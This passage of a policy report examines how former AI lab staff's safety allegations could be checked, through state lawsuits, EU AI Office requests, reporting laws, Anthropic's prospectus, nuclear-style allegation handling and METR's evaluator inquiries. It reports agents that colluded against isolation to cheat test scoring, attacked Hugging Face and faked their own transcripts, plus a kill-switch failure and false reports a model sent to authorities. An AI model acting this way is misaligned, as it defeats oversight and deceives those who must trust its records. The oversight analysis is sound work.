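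Requests 8 and 9 in Alabama's demand to OpenAI come closer than any other published demand to seeking the evidence needed to verify many departing employees' claims. They would probably cover the two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could not choose which of their emails to include. But answering would also put people at risk, because OpenAI's own lawyers would have to list everyone who had complained about testing, including current employees who had done so discreetly. Alabama has published the requests but no answers to them.

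Some attorneys general have already sued. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI and Altman of deceiving consumers and endangering users. It includes Leike's "shiny products" post, the Superalignment team's missing compute, Saunders' criticism and the rushed week of GPT-4o tests. The footnotes to those passages cite press articles, public posts and material from the Musk case, so the complaint isn't an independent finding that the former employees were right. Florida's lawyers claim "personal knowledge" only of the defendants' public statements. They make every other allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but haven't yet proved it.

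The complaint is less accurate than its sources on some details. The lawyers date the 20 percent pledge to 2022, although OpenAI made it in 2023. They present the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent as fact, without mentioning the dispute over how to calculate the promised share. They also write, without citing a source, that GPT-4o's rushed review led Sutskever and Leike to leave. Leike did not mention GPT-4o when he publicly explained his departure.

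The complaint does reproduce one message relevant to a question the Musk trial left open. McCauley had testified that OpenAI's directors saw screenshots contradicting Altman's claim that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a safety review. Florida's lawyers, quoting the New Yorker, give the general counsel's reply when someone asked him about such advice: "ugh … confused where sam got that impression." If this message is in one of the screenshots, it supports her testimony, but it can't show whether Altman lied or misunderstood.

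The lawyers also repeat the magazine's account that WilmerHale never wrote a report of its review of Altman's conduct. If that is true, regulators have no report to demand and would have to question the people who were briefed orally. OpenAI would probably argue that legal privilege protects those briefings.

Eight more states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading users about whether its safety testing was adequate and of weakening safeguards for revenue.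 Arkansas wants limits on advanced AI testing until OpenAI has more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

To prove the testing allegation, the states would need to find out what tests OpenAI ran and what it knew when it released each model, and they can now use discovery to ask. But their cases are about what happened to users, so they have little reason to ask for records about extinction risk or about the agents that escaped from tests, except perhaps in Arkansas. Another group of states had been seeking information from OpenAI since at least June, and the company told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). Nothing it handed over has become public.

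### Requests from Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, but it had no power to do so until August 2, 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos.

The office can now demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, and if the answers are insufficient, it can test the model under Article 92. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaches such as inadequate safeguards at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

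The office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not identify the recipients of the safety requests. On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies it had asked for information.

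Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* treats her October statements as the start of a new investigation into the two companies' incidents. She may have been referring to the August requests, since the article lists the same subjects. More specific questions seem to have come later. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on November 6 the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. The companies had already answered the earlier requests, and officials were analysing the replies.

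Virkkunen said that the labs had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but that her officials had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, some of the evidence that former employees describe may never have reached a regulator because nobody at the lab had compiled it.

It is also unclear how far the Act reaches inside a lab. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the office won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as the office thinks happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the office could investigate an attack after it happened, but might struggle to act on a resigning employee's warning about a model still inside the lab.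 Insiders at both companies gave Axios that kind of warning in November.

Everything the public knows about these requests comes from the Commission's announcements and Virkkunen's interviews. The Commission has published none of the labs' answers.

### What labs must report without being asked

Labs now have to produce some records whether or not an investigator asks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff, sets out the duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Companies can sign the code, a set of detailed commitments, to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance in some other way. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports.

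| What the lab must produce | Who sees it | Would it settle a typical departure claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework (California, New York) | Everyone | It shows what the lab promised, not what it did |
| A report on each new model (California) | Everyone, with redactions | Partly, because it shows which risk assessments the lab says it made |
| A model report (EU) | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Often, for claims about rushed testing |
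| Incident reports (California, New York, EU) | Officials | Yes, if the incident is serious enough to count |
| Regular summaries of risk from models used inside the lab (California) | California's emergency services office | Partly, but the lab writes the summary |
| Notice of security incidents (US Super Intelligence Force) | Federal officials and those affected | Only for claims about such incidents |

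The GPT-4o case shows how much difference the EU's rules might make. Under the code, evaluators should have adequate time with a new model, and Kodama and Chen note a recommended minimum of 20 business days. The company must also explain in its model report how it decided to release the model. If OpenAI launched a model today after a single week of testing, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why, and might have much of the answer before any employee resigned. The public would probably see a summary at most.

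Regulators learn a limited amount from incident reports because the American definitions are narrow. In California, a lab has 15 days to report a death or injury caused by loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or the theft of model weights that leads to injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. The same is true of the kill switch failure in Robinson's account. The EU's rules would cover the Hugging Face attack more easily, since they require companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

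None of these duties would make a lab report that it had skipped one of its own tests. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but labs don't have to report their own violations. California would probably learn that the San Francisco researcher's manager had cancelled a test only if she reported it. The fine is also small for a frontier lab. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or about $1 million every eight minutes. At that pace, a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue under the EU's rules could reach about $2 billion.

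A complaint about compute would be hard to verify through any of these reports. The EU's code requires companies to give their risk management staff appropriate resources, so the AI Office could ask for allocation records if someone resigned with a complaint like Jan Leike's. But a company could argue that a team researching how to control future systems was not managing the risks of its current models. None of the reporting duties cover exit agreements, dismissals, or what executives say in private.

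From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized report on disclosures by covered lab employees. These reports may give outsiders their first official indication of how often people inside the labs complain, though not necessarily how often those complaints are correct.

The newest reporting duty has the least legal backing. In October 2026, Anthropic told the authorities about a series of incidents, including fictitious visa applications its Claude model had submitted to the State Department and a false murder report it had sent to Philadelphia police. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House group led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded that AI companies must report security breaches immediately and repair the damage. It also expected Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public. The group's statement specified no penalties,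 according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Anthropic's published report did not give details of all the agencies involved.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business and risks, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. Anthropic published its registration statement, known as an S-1, on October 26, 2026. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company planned to list on the Nasdaq exchange, with trading expected as early as the week before Thanksgiving. A revised version in early November still had no price or listing date.

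The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is about 94 pages long. In it, Anthropic warns investors that its models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that it might not be able to insure against a catastrophic incident. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also admits it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will get them right.

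These warnings are too general to confirm an allegation about a particular launch, but one passage bears directly on Coxon's claim that Anthropic is racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would improve AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If his reading is right, Anthropic has admitted much of what Coxon alleged about its direction, in a document where errors can be costly. thezvi also thinks that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

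American securities law makes the statements in Anthropic's S-1 more reliable than those in a press release. People who buy shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the S-1 without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. "Material" means that a reasonable investor would care, so the rule is more likely to cover a hidden incident that could cost Anthropic billions than a cancelled test that caused no harm. Courts also tend to rule that vague assurances about valuing safety don't mislead investors. But the Ninth Circuit has held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have a reason to mention real incidents, and International Business Times reports that the filing acknowledges "self-preserving" behaviour in some models. The SEC's written comments on the S-1, and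 Anthropic's replies, should also become public some weeks after the review ends.

Once the registration takes effect, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 will also protect Anthropic's staff. Under the act, a listed company may not retaliate against an employee who reports suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor, and it can't force the dispute into arbitration. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in a case against UBS that such an employee doesn't have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate. She has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

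Putting the burden of proof on the employer would help someone who can't prove its motive, because the employer would have to produce its evidence or lose. The protection is limited to fraud, though. An Anthropic researcher who reported only that a model was dangerous would not qualify, but she might if she reasonably believed the company had misled investors about the danger.

A listing doesn't open everything to inspection. Google's parent company has been public since 2004, but outsiders still can't use its filings to check Turner's account of the Pentagon contract, which is probably too small to matter to investors in a company that size. OpenAI, the subject of most of the departure claims so far, plans to delay its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Until then, it doesn't have to publish a prospectus, and its staff don't have the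 protection that comes with one.

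## How do other industries check insiders' allegations, and could AI labs be checked the same way?

Robinson compared AI labs unfavourably with nuclear plants on engineering safeguards. The two industries also treat workers' complaints very differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has staff who take workers' complaints, find out whether they are true and write back with the results. No American agency has to do this for AI lab employees, though outside evaluators have recently begun working inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

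### How the NRC handles an allegation

Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant says her supervisor signed off on an emergency diesel generator test that nobody ran. The generator would power the reactor's cooling pumps if the plant lost outside electricity, so the owner has to test it regularly.

The technician can phone or write to the NRC, or talk to a resident inspector, an NRC employee who works at the plant full time. She doesn't need proof. The agency treats any assertion that something is improper or inadequate in an activity it regulates as an allegation. Its staff record each of her concerns separately.

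A panel of managers and specialists, called the Allegation Review Board, normally meets within 30 days, or much sooner if the plant may be unsafe. It judges how serious each concern is and decides how to check it. The NRC also sends the technician a letter restating her concerns, so she can correct anything its staff misunderstood.

Inspectors could then compare the signed test record with the control-room log and the generator's running hours. If they suspect that the supervisor deliberately falsified the record, the NRC's Office of Investigations can question him under oath. For a less serious concern, the NRC may ask the plant's owner to investigate, and then check its findings. This is the weakest part of the process because it relies on the company. The agency generally avoids this approach when it would expose the worker or when the managers she has accused would run the inquiry.

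If the work takes more than about six months, the technician gets a progress letter. At the end, a closing letter explains what the staff did about each concern and whether they substantiated it. She can write back if she thinks they missed something. If the owner broke a rule, the violation normally appears in a public inspection report that doesn't name the technician.

Anyone who thinks the NRC itself has acted improperly can complain to its inspector general. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) lists, in its report for the six months to March 2026, an investigation into an alleged departure from a goal for core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that an accident will damage a reactor's fuel. Because the goal is a number, investigators can check the regulator's conduct against it.

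The NRC also handles complaints about safety culture, which are among the hardest to verify. Its inspectors interview staff in confidence about a narrower question, whether workers feel free to raise safety concerns without being punished. In 2016 the NRC concluded that operators at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee did not feel free to do so, and it said this in a public letter to the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority. A similar inquiry at OpenAI in 2024 might have shown whether its safety staff were afraid to object, though not whether the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

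### What the NRC's numbers measure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. It updates its counts for individual sites every month. One table covers only allegations from onsite sources, meaning current and former workers, contractors and people who stay anonymous. These allegations are the nearest equivalent to claims by former AI lab employees. The NRC's figures show that all ten allegations about the Surry plant in Virginia from 2022 to 2025 came from onsite sources.

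The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* ("CY" stands for calendar year) lists 426 allegations between January 2022 and June 2026 for 35 reactor sites, running alphabetically from D.C. Cook in Michigan to Surry. Its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* shows that the agency had substantiated a concern and responded as a regulator in 79 of them, and its *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* shows that another 50 were still open. The NRC had therefore confirmed a concern in roughly 21 percent of the 376 allegations it had finished evaluating.

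The rate varies widely between plants. The NRC substantiated 11 of 20 allegations at River Bend in Louisiana but only one of 19 at Palo Verde in Arizona, where four were still open. Several workers at River Bend may have reported the same problem, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that workers there were more reliable.

The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* counts an allegation as substantiated if the agency has confirmed at least one of the concerns in it. An allegation would therefore count even if the worker was right about a missing signature and wrong about a dangerous valve. The other 79 percent were not necessarily false, since inspectors may have found too little evidence.

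Corporate hotlines have a higher substantiation rate. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of employers, reported that the median organisation substantiated about 45 percent of its reports in 2023. But the employer's own investigators decide which reports to uphold, and many reports are about harassment or unfair treatment by a manager, which have little in common with a skipped safety test.

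Neither figure is comparable to public statements by former AI staff. The NRC counts every allegation it receives, including those from people who never speak to a reporter, while the public hears only the departure claims that someone chose to publish. The NRC also counts only allegations about activities it regulates. A worker's prediction that nuclear power will end in catastrophe would not qualify, but similar forecasts make up much of Coxon's thread. Most importantly, an official eventually reaches a conclusion about each nuclear allegation. Most departure claims have never been examined by anyone with access to the evidence, so they are untested, which is different from the NRC's "not substantiated".

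### What an NRC inspector can rely on

The technician's complaint is easy to check because other people have already decided what the plant must do and what it must write down.

| What an investigator needs | At a US nuclear plant | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | Federal regulations and the plant's licence | Mostly a safety framework that the lab writes and can revise |
| Access | A legal right of entry, without notice | Mostly by the lab's agreement, though the EU's AI Office can test models |
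| Records | Test and maintenance records that the owner must keep | Some documents under EU and state law, but rarely the messages behind a decision |
| An answer for the person who complained | Letters from the NRC | Feedback under EU whistleblower rules, but no American equivalent |

Federal rules require a plant's owner to give a resident inspector office space and the same access as a regular employee. METR now has much the same at Anthropic, but under an agreement rather than a law.

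The lack of standards may be a bigger problem than the lack of access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a different one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, "for real". An inspector would need to know which one the company was supposed to follow.

Good safety rules for AI would be hard to write now. Engineers have spent decades learning what makes a reactor fail, and they can say how long a generator should run in a test, but nobody knows how many days of testing would show that a model is safe. An inspector could check whether a lab did what it promised or whether a model escaped from a test, but would often have no agreed way to judge whether the lab's precautions were good enough.

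### Six days at OpenAI

The nearest thing to an NRC inspection at a frontier lab followed the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could and couldn't see. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

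OpenAI gave the three investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The investigators also talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They had to ask for data because they could not search the company's systems. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI responded well when they found gaps, and provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit. Until then, they had worked mainly from about 285.

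Before the investigation started, the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

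OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. The company has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May and kept compromising its own systems after July 13, but the investigators could not look into either.

Within those limits, they learned that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and began working together to cheat the test's automated scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI supplied the data, but this account doesn't rest on the word of a former employee or of OpenAI's press office.

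Logs may not settle a dispute. The agents had worked out how to fake entries in their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least one fake. The investigators found only fakes that were small experiments, but could not rule out subtler ones.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

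OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. It also cut some background about how it had trained and used the main model. The report marks that cut and states on its first page that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

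METR itself has called for more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. He wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and a law to compel companies that would not grant these.

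### METR's staff at Anthropic

The six-day inquiry began after something had gone wrong, whereas an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with staff-like access to a lab's systems, records and people, would already be there. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted evaluators to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models. His precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

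In the same essay he admitted why Anthropic's own reports are not enough. They run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as a concession that a long report may be incomplete.

Under terms Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was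 redacted.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Those in the lowest tier need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

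The part of Anthropic's agreement with METR that is most useful for checking former employees' claims may be that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, mentions this only briefly. An employee who thought her manager had cancelled a required test could tell someone outside the company without resigning or hiring a lawyer. It is unclear how many employees will do so, especially after OpenAI dismissed researchers who had been in contact with outside evaluators.

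In thezvi's view, OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other assessors already fell short of staff-like access. By December he thought both companies were right to admit evaluators but had not delivered the full access they had promised. He doesn't blame bad faith, because labs have intellectual property to protect even when they have nothing else to hide, and protecting it is "expensive and annoying".

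### Three claims that evaluators might have settled

If METR had had the kind of access to OpenAI that it has to Anthropic when Leike complained about compute in May 2024, its staff could have collected the quarterly budgets and the refused requests, and asked McGrew and Murati to explain the refusals. That would probably have shown whether Leike's team was short of compute. To decide whether OpenAI broke its pledge, they would also have needed to know what "20 percent" meant. That would have been easier to establish in 2023, when the people who wrote the pledge could still have put a definition in writing. If OpenAI had objected to publishing its total computing power, METR could have published the team's percentage instead, which does not clearly fall into any of the three categories that Anthropic keeps off limits.

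Robinson's kill switch incident is also a good case for an evaluator, since OpenAI's logs should show what happened. But the August inquiry's scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so even investigators working in OpenAI's offices would have had no right to report on those logs. An embedded team with a broader remit could have done so. After the discovery of the faked transcripts, the team would have wanted records from machines that the agent could not reach.

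Evaluators like METR could not have determined why OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The answer is in personnel records and probably in lawyers' advice, which even Anthropic's agreement excludes. METR would also have been a poor judge, because Korbak was its contact at OpenAI and Greenblatt has since joined its staff. The NRC is better placed in such cases because its investigators can demand records and question managers. It also has a separate category for allegations that an employer punished someone for raising a safety concern. An equivalent for AI would need to be an official body with no ties to either side.

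An evaluator could check a lab's claims as easily as a critic's. For example, METR's staff at Anthropic could presumably check Amodei's statement on X that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

### Objections to evaluators the lab invites

Amodei's banking comparison doesn't quite work, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while banks don't choose their supervisors. Experts have told Reuters that this makes independence a concern. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with companies. They say some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction were affected by concern that the report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions. NRC inspectors don't have to worry about this, because a nuclear plant can't refuse to let them back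 in.

Publication has also been contentious. Days before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The companies' fear is reasonable, because the details an evaluator needs to explain a risk may be the ones a competitor most wants. Anthropic's answer, narrow redactions that METR can criticise in public, seems a fair compromise because readers would at least know that something was missing and whether METR thought it mattered.

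Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week. Both men sell security services, so neither is quite neutral, but Krell's point about staffing is hard to dispute. Six people are still enough to follow up a specific complaint if an employee tells them where to look, but they are much less likely to find a cancelled test on their own.

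Anthropic volunteered for the arrangement, so it could presumably also end METR's access, perhaps just as METR was about to publish something damaging. Withdrawing would hurt its reputation, since it has announced the agreement publicly and METR could say what had happened. That might deter a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but it would matter less to a lab that never invited evaluators in. Amodei accepts that good example will not be enough. In his November essay, as quoted by thezvi, he warns that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

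### Making evaluators compulsory

Proposals to require outside scrutiny became stronger during 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggested that each frontier developer have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. In September, Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

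In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Organisations licensed by a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would audit them, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Licensing would partly answer the objection about independence, because a company could no longer choose any auditor it liked. The draft ran into trouble over whether federal law should override the states' own AI rules, which the Republican Chip Roy called a "non-starter". The pair later introduced a narrower bill that kept the independent audits, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports.

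California published its own recommendations on November 18, including continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation. A second would have companies assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Under a third, independent testers would examine new models, and the government could block unsafe ones. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the other two are a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, and safety thresholds the company must meet before going further. Amodei wants states to stay free to do more, and he opposes exempting compliant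 companies from liability for harm.

A government that can block a model has a reason to listen to the evaluators, which the August inquiry lacked. But thezvi, who agrees with much of the proposal, asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts anyone could write a requirement that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

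Congress may be more receptive once Democrats take control in January, though the White House probably won't be (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That is short of the 60 senators normally needed to end debate on a bill, and far short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

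A law requiring embedded evaluators would not by itself give AI workers what the nuclear technician has. The reported terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic let employees talk to METR but don't oblige METR to investigate what they say or tell them what it found. Lawmakers could require both, for former employees as well as current ones. The evaluator could send its reply to the person who complained rather than to the press, as the NRC does with its closing letters, so a lab would have little reason to object that the reply exposed trade secrets.
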